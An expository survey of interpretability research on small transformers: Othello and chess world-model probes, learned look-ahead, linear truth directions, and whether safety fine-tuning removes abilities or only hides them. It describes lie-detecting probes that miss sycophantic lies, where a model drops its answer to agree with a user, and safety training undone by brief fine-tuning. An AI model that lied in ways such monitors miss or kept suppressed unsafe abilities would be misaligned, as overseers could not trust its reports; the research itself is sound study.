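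The original linear probes failed because the researchers chose the wrong categories, even though they had the network, the rules and unlimited labelled data. They found the mistake because a nonlinear probe had already shown that the network contained the information.

Even the 75% gives no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how well a classifier can predict the colours from a record of who played where and when, without working out any flips. This baseline was right about 80% of the time, while the linear black-and-white probe scored 74% in his replication. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe reached 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

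It is less obvious why a network that only has to name the next legal move would store the whole board. One possible reason is that earlier positions in the move sequence prepare information for later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose computation at each position is trained only to help the prediction at that position. The myopic network represented the board much less well, but it was also worse at the game, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

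### One board or many local rules

A successful probe does not show how the network computes the board. A person would update the board after each move, but an eight-layer transformer cannot do this for 60 moves, because the completed board at one position in the sequence is in a late layer, which the early layers at the next position cannot access. The network therefore has to compute each board mostly from scratch, using the list of moves.

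In 2024, a group of researchers traced some of this computation neuron by neuron and concluded that it was probably a collection of separate rules. When a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule works only at that place on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

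Nanda and colleagues had also found reason to doubt that the network always computes the board before the moves. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. But interventions on the network's representation of the board changed its predictions correctly even in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that the network uses several methods at once.

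Much of this disagreement arises because the two kinds of work address different questions. Probes and interventions test what the activations contain and whether later layers use it, while studies of individual neurons examine how the network computes those contents. Hundreds of local rules can compute a board state that the rest of the network then uses. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which looks for such rules, the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

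There is also some evidence that the board is more than a by-product of one game's rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained transformers on two games at once. In one experiment, the second game was a variant of Othello in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Using the board directions from ordinary Othello to intervene on a game played by the variant's rules worked nearly as well as using the variant's own directions. In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The two games' directions had an average similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions, so the network had learned the same structure under two sets of names. The researchers could run this test only because they had written both games.

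Local rules matter more for reliability. A general procedure for flipping discs would work in any position, but a collection of local rules may fail in positions that ordinary test games never reach.

### Tests on whole games

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual measure, the share of predicted moves that are legal, can miss such gaps. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time without representing the board.

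They propose two tests based on longer continuations. The compression test takes two openings that lead to the same board and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes openings that lead to different boards and looks for continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these differences that the network respects, and precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real. In a third test, they replaced some of the network's moves with other legal moves and recorded how often it still finished the game legally. The results for the two original Othello networks were very different:

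| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random legal moves | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

So the network behind most of the claims about Othello passed. Even when half the moves were replaced with the legal moves it ranked lowest, it finished 97% of games legally.

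The championship network's compression score of 0 is partly unfair. The test counts a continuation as allowed only if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%, but a network trained on expert games can rightly give a bad legal move a lower probability. The test with replaced moves is fairer, and the network failed that too. The comparison still can't show that training on expert play caused the poor results, because the other network was trained on almost 180 times as many games.

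The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about probes, which is that a network can track its location on familiar routes without having a map it can use elsewhere. A transformer trained on the shortest routes between points in Manhattan gave valid directions on 99% of new trips, and a probe could identify the current intersection in 91% of cases. But the transformer's compression score was only 0.10, and forcing it to take a random detour at 1% of turns reduced its valid trips to 69%.

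Chess has more complicated rules than Othello, and networks do worse at it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters on various collections of chess games. An attacker played White, always legally, and succeeded if the network's top-ranked move was ever illegal. The strongest attack chose the move after which the network gave the most probability to some illegal reply. Against an ordinary next-token network trained on 10 million random games, this attack succeeded 97% of the time. Playing random moves succeeded 67% of the time, and playing the legal moves the network ranked highest succeeded 17% of the time. All 24 networks made such errors.

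Two of these networks were trained on 500,000 games each, one on random play and one on strong play. When White played random moves, the network trained on random play made an illegal reply in 95% of games, compared with 82% for the one trained on strong play. When White played the moves the network itself rated most likely, the network trained on random play did better, with illegal replies in 42% of games compared with 51%. The Othello results seem to support the advice to train on random games, but these results show that it is not a general rule.

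Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board that a probe extracts has no causal role in the predictions. For example, when White chose moves that made the probe as inaccurate as possible, the network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal reply in 54% of games, fewer than when White moved at random. But the probes read the last layer, where a network may already have turned the board into scores for moves. The Othello interventions, which did change the predictions, began in earlier layers.

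Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network uses the board when it learns a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a small sample of labelled games, and compared the answers on other games. A network that relies on the board should give similar answers for two games that have reached the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, about the same as an untrained one (0.71), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

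This is a harsh test because a random label depends on all 64 squares in no simple way, so it would be hard to learn even if the network encoded each square clearly. The activations also contain other information, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning doesn't prevent the network from using it. The result is better evidence that the network doesn't summarize a game by its board by default than that it doesn't represent the board at all.

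Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the original Othello network gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. The total rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Sampling moves from the network would therefore produce many more illegal moves than its top-choice error rate of 0.01% suggests.

Supporters of the board interpretation often point to its many replications, which make it unlikely that the original result was a fluke of one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the "mine" and "yours" code even in a one-layer transformer. These replications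 don't answer the objection about gaps, though, because a probe's average accuracy hardly changes if the network goes wrong only in rare positions.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, and by that definition Othello-GPT has one. Vafa and colleagues require correct behaviour after every sequence, which is stricter and more relevant to safety. The network trained on random Othello games comes close to meeting this standard, but the chess networks do not.

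### Scoring sparse autoencoders

A game also gives researchers a list of known features for testing a sparse autoencoder, which they lack for language models. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) scored autoencoders trained on chess and Othello networks by how well they recovered properties such as "there is a knight on F3". They also introduced a training method, p-annealing, that improved both these scores and older metrics that don't need such a list.

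The early results were poor. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT. But Othello may be unusually hard for sparse autoencoders, which could fail there and still work on text. They rely on few features being active at once, whereas every square of a board is always in some state. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that an Othello network with 128 dimensions sometimes had nearly 128 features active together. For language models, it gives 10 to 20 active features as typical for a layer with 512 dimensions.

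The list can also be wrong. If researchers had scored autoencoders on black and white discs, they would have given low scores to any that found "mine" and "yours", which is how the network represents the discs.

Cao and colleagues tried a more practical use, detecting illegal moves without labelled examples. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next and looked for a change around the suspect move. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then repeated the measurement on the outputs of eight kinds of autoencoder. The best raised the figure to about 75%, which is still far from reliable.

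### Looking for search in mazes and chess

Researchers can also use games to test whether a network searches, meaning that it considers future steps before choosing the next one. The worry about learned optimisers depends on networks doing this.

*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* proposes testing whether transformers trained from scratch on mazes learn to search. Each training example lists the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, followed by a start, a target and the correct path. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one path, and a wrong turn at a fork cannot lead to the target without going back. To choose correctly, a network has to take account of what lies beyond the fork. It might do this by search or by recognising familiar stretches of maze. The plan is to distinguish these by testing the network on new kinds of maze, such as larger ones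 or ones with loops, where a general search procedure should work better than learned shortcuts. The paper also proposes finding where a network represents the target and changing that representation, to see whether the network then heads somewhere else.

The findings published so far are mostly about how these networks store the maze. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the transformers gather the maze's connections into the activations at single tokens, and some attention heads track which squares are adjacent. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections. A search procedure would need a map of this kind, but finding one does not establish that the network searches it.

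The best evidence of search comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They examined only its policy network, which suggests moves in a single pass, because the engine's search was written by people rather than learned. In some positions, changing the activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network favored a single line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

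Leela's policy network is a transformer trained from scratch, like the maze networks, but the experiment differs greatly from Othello-GPT. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a network of 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that receives the board as input, with one input position per square. It learned to choose strong moves, not just legal ones, so the researchers knew the rules and the board but had no formula for the best move. The maze project's plan mentions another maze solver that seems to work by eliminating dead ends, but it was a recurrent network that processes images, not a transformer.

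Looking two turns ahead is also a limited form of search, and it may not determine which move the network chooses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Leela's look-ahead also helps it play good chess, which is what its designers trained it to do. The result makes it more plausible that ordinary training can produce internal search, but it is not an example of search towards an unintended goal.

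### State tracking in pretrained models

Othello-GPT never outputs a board, yet researchers can read one from its activations and change it. Alignment researchers would like to do the same with a language model that has information it does not output. Pretrained models track some hidden states. Balcells and colleagues could read and alter a model's beliefs about an artificial process in a long prompt. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which two language models, fine-tuned on short synthetic stories, weakly encoded the state of the situation each story described.

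It is more doubtful whether such states form a consistent whole. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues specified the full arrangement. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, the same further clues should have been acceptable after both, but GPT-4 treated them that way only 21% of the time. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 53%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The tests on Othello and Manhattan were designed to find this same gap between solving a task and representing its states consistently.

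Probing language models is also harder than probing Othello-GPT, because ordinary text already contains much of the information a probe looks for. Garg applied his baseline to earlier claims that Llama-2 represents geography. The spelling of place names alone accounted for half to two thirds of the probes' scores for places in the world and in the United States. The probes still recovered 63–77% of what spelling could not predict, so those claims largely hold. The claim for locations within New York City does not hold, because spelling alone explained 33% of the variation, compared with 22% for the probe on the smaller model and 36% for the probe on the larger.

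The results were worse for claims that a model infers who its user is, which is closer to the unstated knowledge that matters for safety. An earlier study had used linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with 94–98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on only the words of the same conversations and reached 92–98%. The conversations had been written to make each attribute visible, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that the model infers these attributes, though it may well do so.

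A failed probe is not conclusive either. If a researcher looks for "this statement is false" and the model represents "the speaker disagrees with this", the probe may miss information that the model has, as the black-and-white probes did. In Othello, researchers could test new categories against the true board until one matched almost perfectly. To do the same for a language model's unstated knowledge, they would first need conversations where they know what the model has inferred and the wording does not reveal it.

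## True and false statements: how a truth direction forms and which errors are filtered out

To detect when a language model is lying, researchers want to read from its activations whether it treats a statement as true. Linear probes seem to make this possible. In many models, the activations for "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" differ along a "truth direction" that also separates other true statements from false ones. It isn't obvious why a network trained only to predict text would have one, since it must also predict the many falsehoods in that text.

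A truth direction may form because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A network that detects an error early in a text can predict the rest better. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) tested a similar idea with a four-layer transformer trained from scratch on equations written by truthful and untruthful agents. A linear probe could predict whether the model would be truthful, but this was harder if the data contained no truthful type of agent. In real text, style can also indicate that a source is unreliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) used data designed without such cues, so a network could recognise a false statement only if it had learned the true one.

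### The value of one hidden bit

Each training example has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects, such as countries, and *y* and *y′* are attributes, such as capitals. Every subject has one correct attribute. A hidden bit, drawn for each example, determines whether both attributes are correct, which happens with probability *ρ*, or both are random. The network is never given the bit, but once it has memorised the facts it can almost always infer the bit from the first pair, because a random attribute has only a 1 in 512 chance of being correct.

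Suppose that the network has memorised the facts and has to predict *y′*, and that there are *A* possible attributes. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about *ρ* and spread the rest evenly. If it knows the bit, it can be certain in one case and guess evenly in the other. For large *A*, its losses are:

| | Loss if both attributes are correct | Loss if both are random |
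|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bit | −ln *ρ* | −ln(1 − *ρ*) + ln *A* |
| Knows the bit | 0 | ln *A* |

The left column applies with probability *ρ* and the right column with probability 1 − *ρ*. Subtracting the average of the second row from that of the first cancels ln *A* and leaves the gain from knowing the bit:

*H*₂(*ρ*) = −*ρ* ln *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *ρ*)

This is the binary entropy of *ρ*. It is largest at *ρ* = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls to about 0.056 at *ρ* = 0.99 and to zero at *ρ* = 1.

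### How one layer separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a very simple transformer with no MLP and one attention head, which gives equal weight to every token so far. After the attention layer comes normalisation, a step in most transformers that rescales a vector to a fixed length. Each token starts with its own direction, and training adjusts only the matrix that determines what each token contributes to the head's output.

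In the trained matrix, a subject adds the direction that predicts its correct attribute and subtracts its own direction. An attribute adds the direction of the subject it belongs to and subtracts the direction that predicts the attribute itself. If all these contributions have a strength of 1, a true pair cancels completely:

| Pair | From the subject | From the attribute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
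| France, Paris | Paris − France | France − Paris | 0 |
| France, Rome | Paris − France | Italy − Rome | Paris − France + Italy − Rome |

The false pair leaves four directions at right angles to one another, with a squared length of 4.

A linear probe can't use this difference before normalisation. The contributions add up, so the activations for the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. The probe's scores for the two true pairs therefore add up to the same total as its scores for the two false pairs, and no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below.

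Normalisation makes true and false pairs linearly separable. At the position of *y*, the residual stream also contains the token's own embedding and a marker for the second position, each of length 1. The head averages the two contributions, which divides the squared length of their sum by 4, so the total squared length is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. Normalisation then rescales the vector to length 1, which leaves the position marker with length 1/√2 (about 0.71) for a true pair and 1/√3 (about 0.58) for a false one. A probe that reads only the marker's length can tell every true pair from every false one.

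Normalisation also affects the network's confidence. After "France Paris Spain", little is left over from the first pair, so Madrid scores clearly higher than any other attribute. After "France Rome Spain", the leftover Paris term ties with Madrid, and normalising the longer vector shrinks all the scores. The network then gives Madrid a much lower probability, which is appropriate if the second attribute is probably random too.

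### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer network in full, including its embeddings and attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with *ρ* = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even after a false pair. At around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples, a linear probe abruptly began to separate true from false. At about the same time, the network became less confident after false pairs. As in the simpler model, the probe worked only after normalisation.

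The delay probably has a more direct explanation than grokking, which it resembles. The network cannot recognise a false pair until it has learned the true one, and doing so then reduces the loss only slightly. Memorising the facts lowers the loss on *y′* from 6.24 to about 0.12, and using the hidden bit lowers it by another 0.056.

The mathematical analysis predicted that the truth direction would form even when the network was trained only on true statements (*ρ* = 1), and in the simple model it did. The fully trained network formed one at *ρ* = 0.999 but not at 1. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. If every statement is true, the first pair doesn't help predict the second, so a network that can adjust its attention learns to ignore the first pair. The simple model couldn't do this because its attention was fixed.

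They say this does not explain why the direction still forms just below 1. A possible reason is that the gain from the entropy formula at 0.999 is small (about 0.008) but not zero. No large collection of real text is free of falsehoods, so researchers could not have found this boundary in a pretrained model.

### Tests on natural language

The explanation requires false statements to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had marked about 2.1% of the events mentioned as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the label applies to events described as not having happened. In "The company did not close", the closing would count as a false event, although the sentence may be true.

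They also trained small transformers with MLPs on simple English statements from the CounterFact dataset, pairing true statements with true ones and false with false. These networks had two to nine layers, and they too memorised the facts first and developed a truth direction later. Each network saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't explain why a single direction in a language model can work for both geography and arithmetic.

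The researchers tested whether false context lowers the probability that Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, assigns to a true answer. The model had to complete a statement about which language someone speaks. The correct answer's probability was 4.55 times lower after two false statements of the same kind than after two true ones. The researchers then took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, multiplied it by 3, and added it to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false context.

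Both results fit the hypothesis that a model infers how truthful a text is and uses this to predict what follows. They don't show that Llama makes the inference in the same way as the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues call their mechanism one possible route to a truth direction and probably not the only one. They looked for it in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies saved during training:

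| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score (AUC) | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

AUC is 0.5 for a probe at chance and 1 for a perfect one. Memorisation levels off earlier than the model's extra uncertainty after false context, which roughly matches the toy model, but all three measures rise together for much of training, without two distinct phases. More importantly, the researchers found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model may therefore be right about why truth directions form, but its account of how a network computes them failed the only direct test of whether it transfers.

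### What a truth direction represents in larger models

In the toy model, the signal comes from comparing a stated attribute with a memorised one, so it should work best for simple facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where truth directions were reliable mainly when the model only had to recall facts. They appeared in later layers for arithmetic and counting statements, and generalised less well when judging a statement took several steps.

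In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified nearly all negated statements, labeling "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. Poulis and colleagues attribute these errors to surface features of the sentences. A mechanism that only checks whether the city and country match would make the same mistake, so the early layers may contain something like the toy model's comparison. By the middle layers, the probes classified negated statements correctly.

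A toy example is also entirely true or entirely random, so a statement's truth and the reliability of the surrounding text are the same thing. In a conversation, they can differ. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to Gemma 3 27B. By the end, the model's activations placed the false answers to questions on that topic on the "factual" side, while basic science questions mostly stayed where they were. The researchers suggest that the model adapts to a role it infers from the conversation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context substantially affects where a statement falls along truth directions. It also found that moving a premise along the direction partly moves related statements too, much as the first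 pair in the toy model affects the prediction for the second.

Lie detectors that rely on truth probes can miss some kinds of lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including logical and ethical truth. The probes generalised well from one kind to another but were barely better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did detect these lies, so the information was present, but finding it required examples of sycophancy.

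Their interventions also qualify the steering result in Llama-3-8B. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the larger model more confident in correct answers, whereas the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The two results are compatible because Ravfogel and colleagues calculated their steering direction from a single kind of fact.

### When falsehoods are consistent

The false attributes in the toy data are random, whereas many real falsehoods are consistent, such as a misconception that thousands of people repeat in the same form. If every subject in the toy data had one fixed false attribute, knowing the hidden bit would still reduce the loss by *H*₂(*ρ*), so training would favour tracking it just as much. But the bit would now distinguish two consistent sources, and at *ρ* = 0.5 nothing in the data would indicate which one was true.

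Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, studied which answers a network favours when its training data contain contradictory answers. The networks were transformers with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears with both a correct solution and a wrong one. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. In the version with random errors, a slip in one step might give 2*x* + 11. In the version with a coherent false rule, the same mistake occurs in every problem of that type. If the rule is *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, the wrong answer to this problem is 2*x* + 5.

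The first version of the paper used a corpus in which each problem appeared only once, solved either correctly or incorrectly. Krestnikov then gave the trained networks a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and recorded which one they assigned the higher probability. For the smallest networks, this was the correct solution in 83% of pairs when the errors were random, but in only 47% when the errors followed a coherent rule. When each type of problem had several false rules, chosen at random, the percentage rose with the number of rules.

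Krestnikov explained this by compression. Training a network to predict text is equivalent to finding a short description of the text. Correct mathematics has a short description, and so does a single false rule, but the network has to memorise random errors one by one. On this account, training favours true statements over false ones only when the false ones are harder to compress.

### Why pairwise scores mislead

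The measurement had a flaw. Suppose that a problem has one correct answer and four possible errors, all equally common, and that half of the solutions in the training data are correct. A network that simply reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. It has no preference for the truth, but its score depends on how one measures it:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
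|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.5 is always more than 0.125 | 100% |
| Share against one error | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) | 80% |
| Share against all errors | 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125) | 50% |

Random errors split their half of the probability among four wrong answers, so the correct answer is more probable than any one of them and wins every pairwise comparison. A coherent false rule produces only one wrong answer, which gets the whole half, so the pairwise score is fair. The comparison between random and coherent errors was therefore biased from the start.

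In the revised paper, Krestnikov listed every wrong answer that the program could have produced for a problem and added up their probabilities. A summed share of 50% means no preference. On the corpus with both solutions to every problem, the 86-million-parameter networks had a pairwise accuracy of 87.4% against random errors and a share of 77.6% against a single error, but a summed share of only 59.0%, so they favoured the truth much less than the pairwise score suggested. Against coherent rules, the summed share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four sizes. It was below 50% partly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which tends to make them more probable.

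Smaller networks had summed shares of 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% against random errors. A network that hasn't learned the mathematics also scores low, so these results don't show that the smaller networks preferred falsehoods. Krestnikov checked this by training networks on a similar corpus without errors, where a perfect score is 100%. The smallest networks reached 64.1% and the largest 99.7%.

### How the controls overturned the first explanation

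The compression account predicts that the preference for truth should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. Krestnikov had seen such a trend in the experiment with several false rules, but it disappeared when he rescored the same networks:

| Number of false rules | Pairwise accuracy | Summed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
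| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The large jump from one rule to two matches what splitting would produce. These were the smallest networks, so the decline in the right-hand column may be due to their poor mathematical ability, but it does not support the original claim.

A second control increased the description length of the false system over four levels (1, 4, 16 and 64). In the 86-million-parameter networks, the summed shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The truth had its largest advantage over the simplest false system, the opposite of what compression predicts. As Krestnikov notes, this result is also an exception to the finding that networks have no preference between the truth and a single coherent rule.

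He then tried errors that looked varied but were predictable, because a digit calculated from the problem determined which error occurred. In networks with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the summed share fell below 50%. In the two smaller sizes, it returned to about 50% when the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which the networks learned less well. This suggests that networks favor correct answers over errors they can't predict from the problem, regardless of the false system's length. Krestnikov considers this unsettled, since the networks in different conditions had seen different problems and may not have been equally good at the mathematics. He withdrew the claims that failed these tests and now offers compression only as an interpretation.

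Networks with enough capacity still partly filter out random errors. When Krestnikov gave each problem four random errors and one correct solution, the correct answer's summed share was 36.1%, compared with 20% of the training solutions. Two larger networks of a newer design also showed the effect, with summed shares of 56.8% and 54.9% on new problems, but an older design of similar size gave an unclear result. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the networks mostly followed the majority. With 80% of the solutions using the false rule, the smallest networks preferred the false answer in about 90% of pairs, and splitting does not affect this comparison.

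Pairwise accuracy is still useful because a network that always outputs its most probable answer would be right in the example with four errors, even though it has no overall preference for the truth. Scattered mistakes in training data may therefore do little harm to such a network's answers, but a widely repeated misconception could do a lot.

Krestnikov found the flaw because he had written the program that made the errors and could list them all. He tried to apply the corrected measure to Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had replaced names and other terms with random alternatives of the same type. Each paragraph had an average of 2,764 possible replacements. Networks trained on unaltered paragraphs should have scored near 100%, but none of the four sizes averaged above 5.6%. The small probabilities of so many alternatives added up to far more than the probability of the original. The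 same problem could affect any test of a language model that compares a true sentence with a single false one, and for most sentences nobody can list all the false alternatives.

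## Safety fine-tuning of a model whose abilities are all known

Nobody can list all of a language model's abilities, which is a problem when developers try to remove one. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as dangerous requests paired with refusals. If the model then declines to explain how to make a weapon, it may have lost the knowledge or merely stopped showing it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo earlier safeguards.

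An outsider cannot easily tell whether fine-tuning removed an ability or only hid it, because a model that fails to show the ability might still show it after a different prompt or further training. Researchers who train a model from scratch on defined tasks know which abilities it had before fine-tuning. They can also train a second model that never had the ability and compare how quickly the two models learn it.

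### Abilities that survive fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of letters from a grammar, a set of rules for building strings at random. Tokens at the start of each string specified a task, such as counting the *a*'s. They then fine-tuned the networks to count only the *b*'s. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting the *a*'s, as before, and adding 1. This method gives the correct answer, 3, for "abbab", but it gives 4 for "aaab", which has only one *b*.

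Networks that had seen few questions about *b*'s in pretraining learned this shortcut. They stopped giving the number of *a*'s and seemed to have lost the ability to count them. But in most cases, a linear probe could still recover the number of *a*'s from their activations. After fine-tuning with small weight updates, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the network worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an intact ability a wrapper.

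They also retrained the networks on the original task. Networks that had often seen questions about *b*'s recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps. Networks with the shortcut, where the evidence for a wrapper was clearest, needed about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a control network that had learned to count *b*'s first.

A second experiment used TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. The researchers trained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The two models differed once the researchers trained both to write twists:

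| Steps of training on twists | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The percentages are noisy (another model went from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300), but all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control at both points. Nobody could have distinguished the first two models by their stories at step 0.

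### Operators and operands

A letter-counting task has no equivalent of a dangerous request. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) added one by splitting each request into an operator (the task) and an operand (what the task applies to). "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe, so a request's safety depends on both the operator and the operand.

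In the synthetic version, the operand is a string of 15 to 25 tokens from a grammar. An operator replaces each token with another according to a fixed table, and each request applies two operators in turn. The grammar produces two groups of operands, one mostly safe and one mostly unsafe. The sizes of the sets that the researchers chose imply this division of the ten operators used in safety training:

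| Number of operators | With a mostly safe operand | With a mostly unsafe operand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safe | Safe |
| 6 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

For six of the ten, a network has to use both parts. The researchers first taught a transformer with about 3 million parameters to apply every operator. They then trained it to keep answering safe requests but output only a "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal, for unsafe ones.

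They compared three training methods. Supervised training reduces the loss ℓ on the preferred answer. The version of unlearning they used also raises the loss on the answer to avoid, so it minimises ℓ(preferred) − *γ*ℓ(avoided), where *γ* is a small constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, using the model before safety training as a reference. With the higher of two learning rates, the results were:

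| Method | Correct output on safe requests | Null output on unsafe requests | Original output on unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.9% | 99.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO | 98.6% | 99.6% | 11.8% |
| Unlearning | 99.8% | 99.9% | 5.0% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100%, so they must come from different test conditions. The methods look equally good in the first two columns, but the last column suggests that supervised training left much more of the original behaviour recoverable.

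### How a small weight change separates unsafe requests

Because the researchers had the network from before and after safety training, they could subtract one set of weights from the other. They concentrated on the first matrix of the MLP in the last two layers and called the difference Δ*W*. Any matrix can be split into pairs of directions, each pair with a strength called a singular value. For an activation vector *a*, the change adds

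Δ*W* *a* = Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *a*) *u*ᵢ

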